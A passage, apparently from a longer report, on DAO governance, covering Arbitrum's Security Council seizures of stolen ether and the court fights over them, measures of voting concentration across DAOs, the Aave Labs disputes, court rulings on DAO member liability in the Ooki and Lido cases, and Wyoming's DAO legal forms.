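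The new holders soon had reason to doubt this. That spring, the Arbitrum Foundation, a Cayman Islands body that supports the DAO, asked them to vote on AIP-1, the proposal for the DAO's basic rules and the Foundation's funding. It then emerged that the Foundation had already moved some of the tokens that the vote was supposed to authorize. The need for someone to set up a DAO before it has voting members doesn't explain why the Foundation presented a decision it had already begun to carry out as an open question. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* still dates the original rules from the day AIP-1 appeared on the forum, not from any vote. The current version does list spending from the Foundation's administrative wallet among the matters members vote on.

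### Seven weeks or no delay

The token holders and the council both have "owner" privileges over Arbitrum One, which means that either can replace its core programs. The holders' route is much slower. A change to the chain's software needs a "constitutional" proposal, and Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), a proposal from the spring of 2026, sets out the usual timetable:

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
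| Discussion on the forum | 7 |
| Advisory poll | 7 |
| Notice before the binding vote | 3 |
| Binding vote | 14 |
| Wait on Arbitrum One | 8 |
| Message to Ethereum | at least 7 |
| Wait on Ethereum | 3 |
| Total | about 49 |

To pass, a proposal needs more votes for than against. Votes in favour and abstentions together must also reach a quorum of half of all delegated tokens, though the quorum is never below 150 million ARB or above 450 million.

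An emergency action by the council skips all of these steps. Under the constitution, the council may use this power only in "a true security emergency", such as a critical vulnerability that could compromise a chain's integrity, confidentiality or availability. Afterwards it must publish a report on what it did and why.

Every year an election replaces six of the 12 members. During the last two weeks of voting, the weight of a new vote falls gradually to zero, so nobody can win a seat with a burst of votes at the end. The Foundation removes nominees who fail its compliance check. The constitution advises against electing more than three people from one organization, because four could block any action.

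Token holders can remove a council member early only if five sixths of the votes cast are in favour, but a simple majority can abolish the whole council if enough holders vote.

### The KelpDAO freeze

KelpDAO takes deposits of ether, stakes them and issues a token, rsETH, as a receipt. On 18 April 2026, thieves attacked its bridge, a program that moves tokens between blockchains. The bridge released 116,500 rsETH on Ethereum, worth about $292 million, although nobody had destroyed the matching tokens on the other chain. The thieves deposited most of this rsETH with the lending service Aave and borrowed about 83,000 ether against it, leaving Aave with collateral that was not fully backed by ether.

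Two days later, an account on Arbitrum One that investigators linked to the theft held 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million. Nine council members signed a transaction that took the ether. The council's report, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), gives the time as 11:26 p.m. on 21 April, New York time. But The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared 23 hours earlier, so the freeze must have happened on 20 April.

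The council did not have the account's private key, which an owner normally needs to sign a transfer. But Arbitrum One also accepts instructions from Ethereum through a program called the Inbox, and it relies on the Inbox to identify the sender. Anyone who can replace the Inbox's code can therefore send an instruction in someone else's name.

The council installed a new version of the Inbox, used it to order a transfer as if the order came from the thief, and then restored the original code. It did all this in a single Ethereum transaction, so no other user could send anything through the altered program. The ether went to an address from which only further action by Arbitrum's governance could release it.

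Griff Green, who volunteered in the 2016 rescue of The DAO and was now on the council, wrote on X that members had spent "countless hours" debating the technical, practical, ethical and political sides of the decision. The council's multisig can act as soon as it has nine of 12 signatures, so the nine votes aren't evidence that anyone objected, although Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026) took them as a sign of division.

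The best argument for the freeze is that a constitutional proposal would probably have taken too long to save the money. Such a proposal takes at least six weeks, even without the forum discussion. According to MGR Online's *ความหวังริบหรี่!! แฮกเกอร์ Kelp DAO ฟอกเงินเถื่อน 220 ล้านดอลลาร์ เขย่าความเชื่อมั่นระบบความปลอดภัย DeFi* (2026), the thieves laundered nearly all of the remaining $220 million within six weeks, and investigators could still trace only $1.7 million of it.

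Critics were more worried about the method than about this use of it. Robby Greenfield, who called the freeze "the right call" in a comment under the council's report, pointed out that the same technique works on any account, whether or not it holds stolen money. Other commenters asked who could request a freeze and what conditions justified bypassing a members' vote, and urged the council to publish a policy.

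Critics can also argue from the constitution's wording. The fault was in KelpDAO's bridge, and Arbitrum One was working normally, so the freeze protected people's property rather than the chain. The constitution introduces its example with "such as", so other emergencies may also qualify, and the theft did harm people who used Aave on Arbitrum. But the council's report describes the transaction in detail without explaining why the theft counted as an emergency. Arbitrum's announcement on X said the council had acted "with input from law enforcement" about the thief's identity. The report does not include that evidence, so token holders had to trust nine people's judgement of it.

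### Who should get the ether

On 25 April, Aave Labs, KelpDAO and three other organizations proposed sending the ether to a multisig to help restore the backing of rsETH. Aave Labs offered to cover any legal costs of the Foundation, Offchain Labs and the council members, without limit. Delegates complained that they would be voting on disputed money without the same direct protection. They also disagreed about who should be repaid first. One wanted users on Arbitrum repaid in full before anyone else because Arbitrum had secured the money. Another replied that the money had never belonged to Arbitrum's treasury and that Arbitrum's users had no special claim to it.

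A third group then claimed the frozen ether. On 1 May, lawyers served the DAO with a restraining notice for people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea worth more than $877 million. They included relatives of a South Korean Christian minister whom, according to DL News, North Korean agents abducted in 2000 and presumably killed. Their lawyer Charles Gerstein wrote in *[Constitutional] AIP*, the forum thread about the release, that the notice forbade the DAO to transfer any property in which North Korea had an interest, on pain of contempt of court. The notice named the address that held the ether.

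The freeze had made this claim possible. Under New York law, such a notice binds someone who has possession or custody of a debtor's property. While the ether was in the thief's account, the creditors had nobody they could serve. Once the council had moved it, the creditors could argue that the DAO had custody. Courts have not settled who is legally responsible for a DAO, and Bankless warned that members who helped move the ether might face unlimited personal liability.

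Aave LLC, an American company connected with Aave Labs, asked a federal court in New York on 4 May to cancel the notice. It wanted the creditors' law firm to post a $300 million bond if the court did not do so immediately (Bitcoinist, 2026). The creditors' case depended on North Korea having carried out the theft and acquired an interest in the ether. Aave called the attribution "conjecture from posts on the internet". Protos' *Aave TVL still down 43% since KelpDAO hack* later reported that outside investigators had confirmed the link, which weakened Aave's objection.

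Aave also argued that "a thief does not own what he steals", in the words of The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze* (2026). This argument does not depend on who the thief was. But the thieves had stolen rsETH and borrowed ether against it, so a court may have to decide whether a loan obtained with stolen collateral counts as theft.

The DAO's advisory poll continued in the meantime. Holders of 182.2 million ARB, nearly 91 percent of the vote according to MEXC, supported the release, although acting on the result could have put them in contempt. On 8 May, Judge Margaret Garnett allowed the members to vote on sending the ether to a wallet controlled by Aave LLC, and ordered that voting or taking part in the transfer would not violate the notice. Aave LLC agreed to hold the ether under the same restrictions. The Defiant reported that the judge left all other questions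 open, including who owned the ether.

Aave Labs rewrote the proposal to match the order, and the Arbitrum Foundation advised members to go ahead. L2BEAT's governance team, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, said it voted in favour because the plan would let the DAO end its involvement responsibly. It denied that the court had forced the DAO to act. The denial was literally true, since the order permitted a vote but did not require one. But members could no longer safely send the ether to the multisig they had backed in the poll. They could only approve the route the judge had allowed or leave the ether where it was.

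During the vote, one delegate noticed that the transaction would move 0.05 ether less than the amount in the proposal's text. The difference, worth about a hundred dollars, covered the network fee. He was still right to ask about it, because only the code would take effect.

The members approved the transfer. About six weeks after the theft, MGR Online reported that a hearing on ownership was still to come. By late May, other companies had supplied enough ether to restore the missing collateral, and Aave had declared its markets back to normal, so rsETH holders no longer depended on the frozen ether. The court mainly had to decide whether the creditors or the companies that had supplied the ether would bear the loss.

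### October 2026

The council used its emergency power again on 2 October, this time against a danger to the chain itself. Arbitrum's Stylus feature lets developers write smart contracts in a format called WebAssembly. Developers must store a program on the chain and then activate it. The council raised the activation fee to the largest number the system can store, so nobody could afford it.

*아비트럼, AI 공격 우려에 스타일러스 신규 활성화 차단…기존 계약은 그대로 작동* (채, 2026) reports that the council acted because attackers were using AI tools to write increasingly sophisticated programs. An attacker could build a WebAssembly program by hand, bypassing the usual software, and use it to slow down or stop the chain. The council knew of no attack that could steal users' funds. Contracts already in use kept working, and developers could still renew them but could not activate new versions.

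The suspension of Stylus program activation fits the constitution's idea of an emergency much better than the KelpDAO freeze, because it concerned the chain's availability. It was also precautionary and had no end date. Developers of new Stylus programs had to wait until activation reopened, and the Foundation said it would discuss with the DAO when and how to do that. The Foundation did not disclose how many projects were affected.

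Four weeks later, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed a group linked to North Korea, according to VOA's *Abu Dhabi court gives US orders priority*. The council seized 8,426 ether and about 74.6 million ARB at 00:08 UTC on 30 October, within about a day of the theft, using the same method as in April. The tokens were worth about $31 million, or half a percent of the loss, at the 2 November prices given in Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026).

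The 74.6 million seized ARB also carried voting power. A holder needs one million ARB to submit a proposal, and the seized amount was about half the minimum quorum for a constitutional proposal. If the thieves had kept the tokens, they could have voted on Arbitrum's software and on who sat on its council. This gave the council a reason to act in October that it did not have in April.

Binance asked for the tokens on 5 November. 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) reports that Binance planned to use them to recover what it had spent covering customers' losses. Like Aave Labs, it offered the Foundation, Offchain Labs and the council unlimited protection against legal claims. It also promised to give up the tokens or their value if a court found they belonged to someone else, according to Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets*.

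On 18 November, a court in Abu Dhabi issued an injunction naming the Arbitrum Foundation among those holding frozen assets from the theft. The North Korea creditors had addressed their notice to the DAO, but the Foundation is a registered legal entity and easier to hold responsible. Binance's proposal barred delivery while any court order prohibited it, so winning the vote would not be enough to get the assets delivered.

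By 2 December, holders of 160.6 million ARB had voted in favour, 7 percent more than the 150 million required. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that voting was due to close on 4 December, with a wait of at least 18 days before anyone could move the tokens.

### Nine people and everyone's property

Arbitrum's council has clear advantages over the improvised rescue of 2016. Its members are elected to a published office. They disclosed both seizures promptly, and they cannot decide alone where the money goes unless they claim another emergency. But in 2016, Ethereum's users could refuse the hard fork and stay on the old chain, as some did. When Arbitrum's council replaces a program, the change applies to everyone at once, and only council members can block it, by having at least four of them refuse.

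The later vote is a weaker check on the council than it seems, because members decide where to send the money, not whether the council should have taken it. If they vote against a release, or too few of them vote, the tokens stay frozen. That default makes sense because a freeze that expired without a vote would return the money to the thief. But the same default would apply if the council had frozen the wrong account.

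An innocent owner would have to find delegates with a million votes to put her case to a binding vote, and then persuade holders of at least 150 million ARB to vote for her. She would also lose money if the price fell during the roughly seven weeks this takes. The ether from the Binance theft lost about 30 percent of its dollar value between 2 November and 3 December.

Elections do not solve this problem, because ARB holders choose the council and many of the people whose funds it can seize hold no ARB. Voters like to see stolen money returned to a well-known company, but they gain little by protecting a stranger whose account looks suspicious. Both seizures so far followed large, well-documented thefts, and no one claimed to be the account's legitimate owner. They are evidence that the council can act quickly in an obvious case, but not of how it would handle a disputed one.

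One delegate who voted to send the KelpDAO ether to Aave LLC wanted Arbitrum to adopt a standing policy on frozen assets after the transfer. Such a policy could let the council keep acting quickly but require it to publish its evidence within a few days. It could also let the owner of a frozen account appeal the seizure to someone other than the nine people who signed it.

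## Who held control across many DAOs

In most of the cases so far, a few people decided what to do when the rules didn't cover a situation. But those organizations were in a crisis, and a DAO might still share power widely when it votes on ordinary fees and budgets. Researchers have been able to check this across dozens of DAOs because blockchains record every token transfer and vote.

### Four measures

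Suppose ten people hold a DAO's 1,000 tokens.

| Holder | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 400 | 200 | 150 | 100 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

The simplest measure is the largest holders' share of the votes. A, B and C have 75 percent between them.

The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of voters who together have more than half the votes. Here it is two, because A and B have 600 tokens.

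The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 if everyone holds the same amount and close to 1 if one person out of many holds everything:

Gini = average gap between two holders ÷ (2 × average holding)

The average gap across all 100 pairings, including each holder paired with herself, is 115.6 tokens. The Gini coefficient is this gap divided by twice the average holding of 100 tokens, so it is 115.6 ÷ 200, or 0.578.

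Turnout is the share of tokens whose holders vote. If only B, D and G vote, turnout is 33 percent and B has 200 of the 330 votes. She can decide the outcome alone, even though the Nakamoto coefficient is two.

Many studies report the Gini coefficient, but it is a poor guide to control. If 90 newcomers each receive one new token, the Gini rises from 0.58 to 0.87, yet A and B still have a majority. The Nakamoto coefficient is more useful, but it counts accounts, and one person can own several, so the number of people who can decide a vote may be smaller than the coefficient.

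### Few large voters and low turnout

*Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022) covers every delegation at Compound, the exchange Uniswap and the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives accounts readable names. In all three, holders must assign their tokens to a delegate before the tokens can be used to vote, but they can choose themselves. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to 21 DAOs. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) has more recent figures for the original three.

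| Delegates needed for a majority | March 2022 | January 2023 | Published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound | 8 | 6 | 13 |
| Uniswap | 11 | 11 | 16 |
| ENS | 18 | 19 | 1 |

The ENS figures may conflict because the studies counted different accounts. The 2023 study left out smart contracts, one of which held about 61 percent of all ENS tokens under a time lock.

Compound and Uniswap were among the less concentrated of the 21 DAOs. In 17 of the 21, fewer than ten delegates together held a majority, and in 12, three or fewer did.

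This could be ordinary representation if many small holders had chosen those delegates. That was partly true at ENS, where delegates who got no more than half of their tokens from any one holder had about half the votes. At Compound and Uniswap, such delegates had about 10 percent of the votes or less. Most delegates there mainly represented one large holder, who in many cases may have been voting from a second account.

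Turnout was low too. Fritsch and colleagues found that the average vote at Compound and Uniswap drew less than 10 percent of all tokens, or 15 percent of those in circulation. They also looked at how delegates used their votes. Uniswap's second-largest delegate had almost 12.8 million tokens and had never voted. Barbereau and colleagues had earlier examined token ownership and turnout at nine lending, trading and similar services, including Aave and MakerDAO.

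In the study, the large delegates were the biggest ones who together held 90 percent of the votes. They disagreed with the small delegates on only 6 of 84 proposals at Compound and 1 of 10 at Uniswap. That suggests the large delegates seldom forced decisions on the rest, but the study covered only final, binding votes. A Uniswap proposal first has to pass two informal polls, and proposals that large holders disliked may have failed there.

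The broadest recent study, *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026), found similar results in 48 DAOs with large treasuries, using data from September 2025. In 39 of them, the top ten holders had more than half the voting power. Thirty-six required holders to register before voting, and on average holders had registered only 21 percent of the tokens outside treasuries and staff lockups.

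One reason is that many people keep their tokens on an exchange, which controls the account. In 14 of those 36 DAOs, exchanges and lending services held more tokens than voters had registered. When the exchange Binance registered to vote at Uniswap in 2022, people objected that the tokens belonged to its customers. Binance withdrew and called the registration a mistake, but the customers still could not vote unless they moved their tokens.

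Some DAOs require voters to lock up their tokens. This discourages takeovers, because an attacker cannot sell straight after the vote, and none of the DAOs in the study that used such locks had suffered an attack by someone buying votes. But at Curve, an exchange, the locks helped an intermediary called Convex gain a majority of the votes. A holder must lock her tokens for four years to get the most votes and income, so many prefer to hand them to Convex, which locks them and issues tradable receipts that earn income but carry no votes. Convex ended up with 53 percent of the voting power at Curve, and a similar service, Aura, had 65 percent at Balancer.

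### Who holds the keys

Votes matter less if someone can change a DAO's program without a vote. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024) found 665 DAOs whose governance contracts included special powers that unknown parties could control, though it does not show that anyone used these powers to interfere. It also found that 99 percent of DAOs did not provide documentation of their governance process.

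Anyone can read a contract to see which account has special powers, but the contract doesn't show who owns that account. Nine keys to a multisig may belong to nine strangers, nine employees of one company or one person with nine devices. It can even be hard to confirm that a multisig exists if the money is held outside the DAO's own contracts, as Terra's reserve was.

In 2021 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, argued that some centralization is unavoidable because developers cannot write code to cover every possible event. Hart had made the same point about paper contracts.

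This argument is sound, but it does not show that only a few people can decide. Token holders could keep the power to decide, as MakerDAO's did in March 2020 when they changed its auction rules within a day. The case for letting a small group decide depends on speed and expertise. Gandorfer and Micheler (2025), in *Decentralized Organizations*, draw on the economic theory of the firm, which holds that managers can respond to new circumstances by giving orders, while the parties to a contract have to renegotiate it. They conclude that some DAOs have adopted a firm's hierarchy and others have not, and that autonomy and decentralization remain mostly aspirations.

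### Founders without a majority

Founders can steer a DAO without a majority of votes or an admin key. They wrote the code and understand it best. They often own the brand and the website through which most people use the program. They also draft many of the proposals, which other token holders can only accept or reject.

*Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a review of research on DAOs, cites a study of 872 DAOs. In about 66 of them (7.54 percent), the project's owners, developers and other contributors had enough votes on average to decide matters alone. The review also cites evidence that people who managed proposals traded on inside knowledge and earned 9.5 percent more than the market.

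#### Aave Labs and the Aave DAO

At Aave, the lending service that accepted the stolen KelpDAO tokens as collateral, AAVE token holders vote on loan terms, treasury spending and code changes. Aave Labs, founder Stani Kulechov's company, develops the software and controlled the website aave.com.

In late 2025 people began to argue about the fees from a token-swapping feature on the Aave website. According to Protos' *Aave brand dispute rumbles on as founder buys £22M London property*, a delegate, Ignas, said the feature had earned $5 million in six months and that this money had "quietly changed hands". Kulechov replied that the fees were "outside of the Aave Protocol", meaning the lending program that the DAO governs.

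On 21 December, Boado (2025), in *[ARFC] $AAVE token alignment. Phase 1*, proposed that the DAO should own the Aave name, web domains and social media accounts. Ernesto Boado, who had co-founded the DAO contractor BGD Labs, wanted comments before any vote. The next day Aave Labs submitted his text for a vote without consulting him, and voting ran from 23 to 26 December. The poll counted the tokens each account held when Aave Labs created the poll, so anyone who kept tokens on an exchange had no chance to move them in time.

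Voters cast 994,840 tokens against the proposal and 62,960 for it, with 741,600 abstaining. In the forum discussion, also titled *[ARFC] $AAVE token alignment. Phase 1*, Boado estimated that between 600,000 and 700,000 of the votes against came from a single group of accounts around Aave Labs, though he invited corrections. Without those votes, the proposal would still have lost by more than four to one, but abstentions would have outnumbered the votes for and against combined. Boado took the abstentions to mean that the text was not ready for a vote.

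Defenders of the result pointed out that Aave Labs had followed the rules and that turnout was among the highest in Aave's history. Turnout was about 11 percent of all AAVE, by the figures above. One defender also argued that most of Aave's income came from the lending program, not the website. But Aave Labs had chosen when people voted and which draft they voted on, and it didn't need a majority for either choice.

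In February 2026 Aave Labs, a contractor to the Aave DAO, offered to pay the DAO all revenue from its Aave products and proposed a foundation to hold the brand. In return it wanted $25 million in stablecoins and 75,000 AAVE, with a further $17.5 million if it launched certain products. The proposal passed its first poll with 52.6 percent. Marc Zeller, founder of the Aave Chan Initiative, another contractor and a large delegate, said that about 233,000 of the votes in favour came from accounts linked to Aave Labs. The Block's *'Aave will win' proposal clears temp check with 52.6% backing* reports that, by his count, the proposal would have lost by 497,100 to roughly 387,000 without those votes.

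The binding vote in April was less close. The Cryptonomist's *Aave governance approves $25M funding for Aave Labs* (2026) reports a result of 522,780 to 175,310, so the funding would have passed even without 233,000 of the votes in favour. But the opposition was leaving the DAO. Oramas's *Aave DAO Approves $25M Grant Despite Internal Pushback* (2026) reports that the Aave Chan Initiative, BGD Labs and the risk adviser Chaos Labs had all announced their departure. The DAO thereby lost experts who did not depend on Aave Labs.

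In October 2026 voters approved the first step towards the foundation, according to Blockworks' *Aave Token Transparency Filing*. The foundation would be a Cayman Islands company, and CoinGape's *AAVE Price Jumps 8%* reports that the DAO could appoint and remove its directors. The trademark and main domains were still outside the DAO's control, and transferring them would require further votes. Ten months after Boado's proposal failed, holders had a plan for much of what he had asked for, but Aave Labs had written the plan and won its own funding first.

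#### DAOs that stopped voting

Other projects gave up token voting, at least for a time. In June 2025 the team behind Jupiter, a trading service on the Solana blockchain, suspended its DAO's votes for the rest of the year. The team's ability to do this was a better sign of who had control than the result of any earlier vote. ApeCoin's holders, by contrast, made the decision themselves. They voted the same month to close their DAO and pass its work to a new organization created by Yuga Labs, the company behind the Bored Ape collectibles.

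### Are companies and states any different?

Defenders of DAOs reply that few shareholders study company resolutions, many citizens do not vote, and both groups leave most decisions to representatives. They are right that low turnout alone does not make a DAO a sham.

Turnout in DAOs is still far below the rate of about 70 percent that Fritsch and colleagues cite for shareholders of American companies. Part of the gap has a technical cause. Stockbrokers can pass votes on to the customers whose shares they hold, and Pahari and colleagues propose that crypto exchanges do the same by dividing their votes among their customers. This would help people who want to vote but can't, though not those who aren't interested in voting.

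The comparison with states is weaker. Citizens have one vote each and cannot legally buy more, so a very large number of people decide even a national election with poor turnout. At Compound, an average of about 20 delegates voted on each proposal in early 2022.

Companies are a closer match, since some founders of listed companies can also outvote everyone else. But directors have legal duties to their company, and large shareholders in listed companies usually have to disclose their stakes. Aave's holders had no such disclosures to help them find out who was voting. During the dispute, Kulechov said he had not voted with $15 million of AAVE he had recently bought. Another forum member replied that Kulechov owned many other tokens and asked which of those he had used. In February 2026 the DAO narrowly rejected a proposal for mandatory disclosures. According to Protos' *Is Aave Labs’ proposal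 ‘extractive’?*, Zeller suspected that undisclosed accounts linked to Aave Labs had heavily influenced that vote too.

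## Ooki DAO and Lido DAO: how courts decided who answers for a DAO

Customers who lose money through a company's mistake can sue the company. It has a registered address where somebody must accept legal papers, and its shareholders normally risk only what they paid for their shares. An unregistered DAO has no such address and no directors, and its members may know each other only by pseudonyms, yet it can hold millions of dollars and lose other people's money. If someone sues, a judge has to decide whether there is an organization to sue, how to notify it and who pays if it loses. The creditors who claimed Arbitrum's frozen ether raised these questions in 2026, but American courts had begun to answer them in 2022, in two cases about a lending service called bZx.

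### Giving it all to the community

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran bZx, a service for lending cryptocurrency and trading with borrowed money, through a company called bZeroX. In August 2021 the company handed the service, which then held $80 million, to a DAO and dissolved. *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, quotes Kistner's explanation on a public call. If regulators asked the founders to comply with the law, he said, they would be unable to do anything "because we've given it all to the community."

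According to the users who later sued, one developer still had private keys that let him move everything the service held on two of its three blockchains. On 5 November 2021 he opened a Word document attached to a fraudulent email, and a thief used his keys to take about $55 million. The DAO's members voted to compensate victims with "debt tokens", which the DAO would gradually buy back. The victims claimed that full repayment would take thousands of years. In December the service moved to a successor, Ooki DAO, which worked the same way.

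### Serving papers through a chat box

In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, fined bZeroX and its founders $250,000 and sued Ooki DAO. It alleged that bZeroX and then the DAO had offered trading with borrowed money outside a registered exchange, acted as an unregistered broker and ignored anti-money-laundering rules.

The DAO had no address, so the CFTC sent its papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice on its online forum (Winston & Strawn, *DAOs Watch Out*, 2024). Several crypto groups and investment firms objected that this did not properly notify anyone. Judge William Orrick had the CFTC also serve Bean and Kistner, because they were known token holders, and then accepted the service. He treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group of people who pursue a common purpose under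 a common name and who, like a club, can be sued as a group without having registered.

The CFTC counted token holders as members of the association if they had voted their tokens on running the business. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, arguing that nothing in the law made voting the test and that using it would punish people for taking part in governance. Someone who voted once on a harmless question could be liable for the DAO's violations, while someone with the same number of tokens who had ignored every vote would not be.

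Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO. A lawyer explained in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* that anyone who did might identify themselves as a liable member. On 8 June 2023, Judge Orrick entered a default judgment, which a court can give when the defendant does not respond. He imposed a penalty of $643,542 and permanently banned the DAO from trading and registration. He also ordered the DAO and the companies providing its web hosting and domain name to take down the website, though no company could delete the smart contracts from the blockchain.

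The CFTC (2023) called the decision "precedent-setting" because the court held that a DAO is a "person" under commodities law and can therefore violate it. Blockworks noted that default judgments have limited force as precedent, since nobody argues the other side. The earlier ruling on service is better evidence of how a judge would treat a DAO, because the crypto groups argued against the CFTC's position before Orrick decided. The court did not address in either ruling whether a small holder who voted once would have to pay.

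### Partners without knowing it

Nineteen users who had lost a combined $1.7 million in the bZx theft sued under a different legal theory, that the founders, their companies and two investment firms were partners in a general partnership. In California, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners, even if they never registered or meant to form a partnership. Each partner is liable for all of the partnership's debts.

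Suppose the accounting-software DAO, with its $4 million treasury, is a partnership and a court awards its users $10 million for a faulty update. Once the treasury is gone, the users can demand the other $6 million from any partner. A fund with 3 percent of the tokens might have to pay the full $6 million and then try to recover the other partners' shares from people it cannot identify.

In March 2023 the court in the *Sarcuni* case found that the users had plausibly described a partnership of everyone who held the DAO's token. Holders could propose and vote on hiring, policy and paying themselves from the treasury. The founders' side argued that these rights were too narrow, but the court replied that a partner need not control the whole business. The founders' side also argued that unlimited liability for every holder would radically extend partnership law. The court was unsympathetic because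 the founders could have registered a company with limited liability but chose not to, and it quoted Kistner's remark about regulators. The case went ahead against Kistner and the two investment firms. The court dismissed the claims against the founders' companies because the complaint did not show that they had held tokens or helped run the DAO, and it dismissed the claims against Bean on other grounds.

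Under this theory, a victim who owns even one token is also a partner in the business she is suing. A second California court had to deal with this problem in a case about Lido, the staking service.

#### Lido and its investors

Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of Lido's LDO tokens on an exchange in the spring of 2023 and sold them at a loss. He sued Lido DAO for failing to register the tokens as securities. One of Lido's three founders lived in Cyprus, another lived on the Cocos Islands, and the third's whereabouts were unknown. So Samuels also sued four American investors: Andreessen Horowitz, Dragonfly, Robot Ventures and Paradigm, which had bought 10 percent of all LDO.

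LDO holders voted to have an entity respond to the lawsuit, with 51 million tokens in favour and none against, according to CoinGape. Dolphin CL, a company, appeared in court and argued that Lido was just software, which had no employees and could not be sued, and that its token votes were only "polls". Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024). According to the complaint, which he had to assume was true at this stage, Lido had a treasury and more than 70 employees, and its token holders chose who would do the staking. Samuels was suing the people who ran that business, so it did not matter that anyone else could copy the code.

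A better argument from the investors was that anyone could buy or sell LDO, whereas new partners normally need the consent of every existing partner and a partnership must buy out those who leave. Chhabria answered that partners can change both rules by agreement, even an unspoken one. Lido's founders had implied such an agreement by designing Lido so that people could join by buying tokens. The investors also said that none of them had ultimate control of Lido. But California law requires only that partners have a right to take part in management and that the partnership as a whole control the business.

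Samuels claimed that only token holders able to take a meaningful part in running Lido were partners. Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz easily met that test because they had influenced or promised to influence Lido's governance. Dragonfly was a closer case, but it had used its tokens to vote in favour of selling itself more of them. The judge dismissed the claims against Robot Ventures because the complaint showed little more than that the firm had bought tokens and that Lido valued its expertise.

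The three definitions of a member give different results for the same holders:

| | Voters (CFTC) | All holders (*Sarcuni*) | Holders with meaningful influence (*Samuels*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large fund that votes and advises | liable | liable | liable |
| Large fund that does neither | not liable | liable | unclear |
| Small holder who voted once | liable | liable | probably not liable |
| Small holder who never voted | not liable | liable | not liable |

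Samuels's definition best fits researchers' finding that a few large holders usually make a DAO's decisions. It also fits his claim that LDO is a security, since the SEC's 2017 finding on The DAO's tokens rested partly on how little control ordinary holders had. But the definition is vague about how much influence is enough, and it gives a large fund a reason to stay silent. Chhabria left open whether the evidence would show a partnership of the founders alone or of all LDO holders.

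The ruling alarmed the crypto industry. DL News quoted a warning that even posting in a forum could make someone liable, but Judge Chhabria did not hold that, and his dismissal of Robot Ventures suggests otherwise. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, on Eric Goldman's blog, raised a more serious concern, that someone who buys tokens later could become liable for everything the DAO had already done. But Chhabria noted that California law may protect new partners from claims over earlier acts.

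#### What has happened since

In September 2025 the court in the Lido case held that the right to private arbitration had been lost through months of litigation, according to Duane Morris' *Key Crypto Class Action Trends, Rulings* (2025). The following month a federal appeals court reached the same conclusion in a similar case about Compound. These rulings kept the lawsuits in court but did not decide who was a partner.

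Samuels may never get an answer to that question. His claim depends on LDO being a security. Goodwin's *Digital Currency & Blockchain Briefing* reports that in March 2026 the SEC published an interpretation that most crypto assets are not themselves securities. The interpretation does not decide a private lawsuit, but if the court finds that LDO is not a security, it can dismiss the case without ruling on the partnership.

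Lido now has foundations with named officers, and Lido co-founder Vasiliy Shapovalov directs one of them. Blockworks' *Lido Token Transparency Filing* (October 2026 copy) still states that "no single person or entity" can control the DAO. That may well be true, but it would not have helped the investors in 2024, because the judge did not require any one investor to have control.

### Registering a DAO

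Members can avoid this uncertainty by registering. Wyoming passed a law in 2021 that lets a DAO become a limited liability company (LLC), whose members normally risk only what they put in. The DAO files a public document, appoints an agent in the state to receive legal papers and identifies the smart contracts that help manage it. It can state that it is managed by its members or by an algorithm, but it may choose an algorithm only if its smart contracts can be changed. Under the law as passed, a DAO that approves no proposals and takes no action for a year must dissolve.

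American CryptoFed became the first DAO to register, in July 2021. That November the SEC began proceedings to stop it from registering its tokens, so becoming a company did not settle its position under securities law. Another early adopter, CityDAO, used the law to buy 40 acres in Wyoming. Tennessee passed a similar law in 2022, and Utah passed a DAO act in 2023.

The company form suits a small group better than a DAO whose tokens are constantly traded. In 2024 Wyoming therefore created the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA, for groups of at least 100 members. People can join by acquiring a token. The association can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, and members are not liable for its debts merely because they belong to it. It can run a profitable business and pay people for their work, including voting, but it cannot pay dividends to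 members.

Nouns, a DAO that sells digital collectibles, adopted the DUNA form in 2024. Uniswap's token holders voted to do the same in 2025 and set aside money for back taxes and legal costs. No court appears to have tested whether a DUNA protects its members. California's partnership law helps them because it generally excludes organizations formed under other kinds of statute. But the form is of little use to people who bought tokens to share a DAO's profits, and registering does not cancel debts that members already owe. According to Legal 500's *What Are The Legal Risks Of Running A DAO* (2026), courts still usually treat an unregistered DAO as a partnership or an unincorporated association.

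### A company with no members

These statutes assume that an organization has people in it. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that ordinary American company law does not require this. His method has four steps:

1. A person sets up an LLC with herself as the only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, which says that the company will do whatever a certain program decides.
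3. She transfers the program and some money to the company.
4. She resigns as a member.

Only the company is a legal person, so if the program decides to rent a server, the company signs the contract and owes the rent. In practice, software can own property, make agreements and sue through the company.

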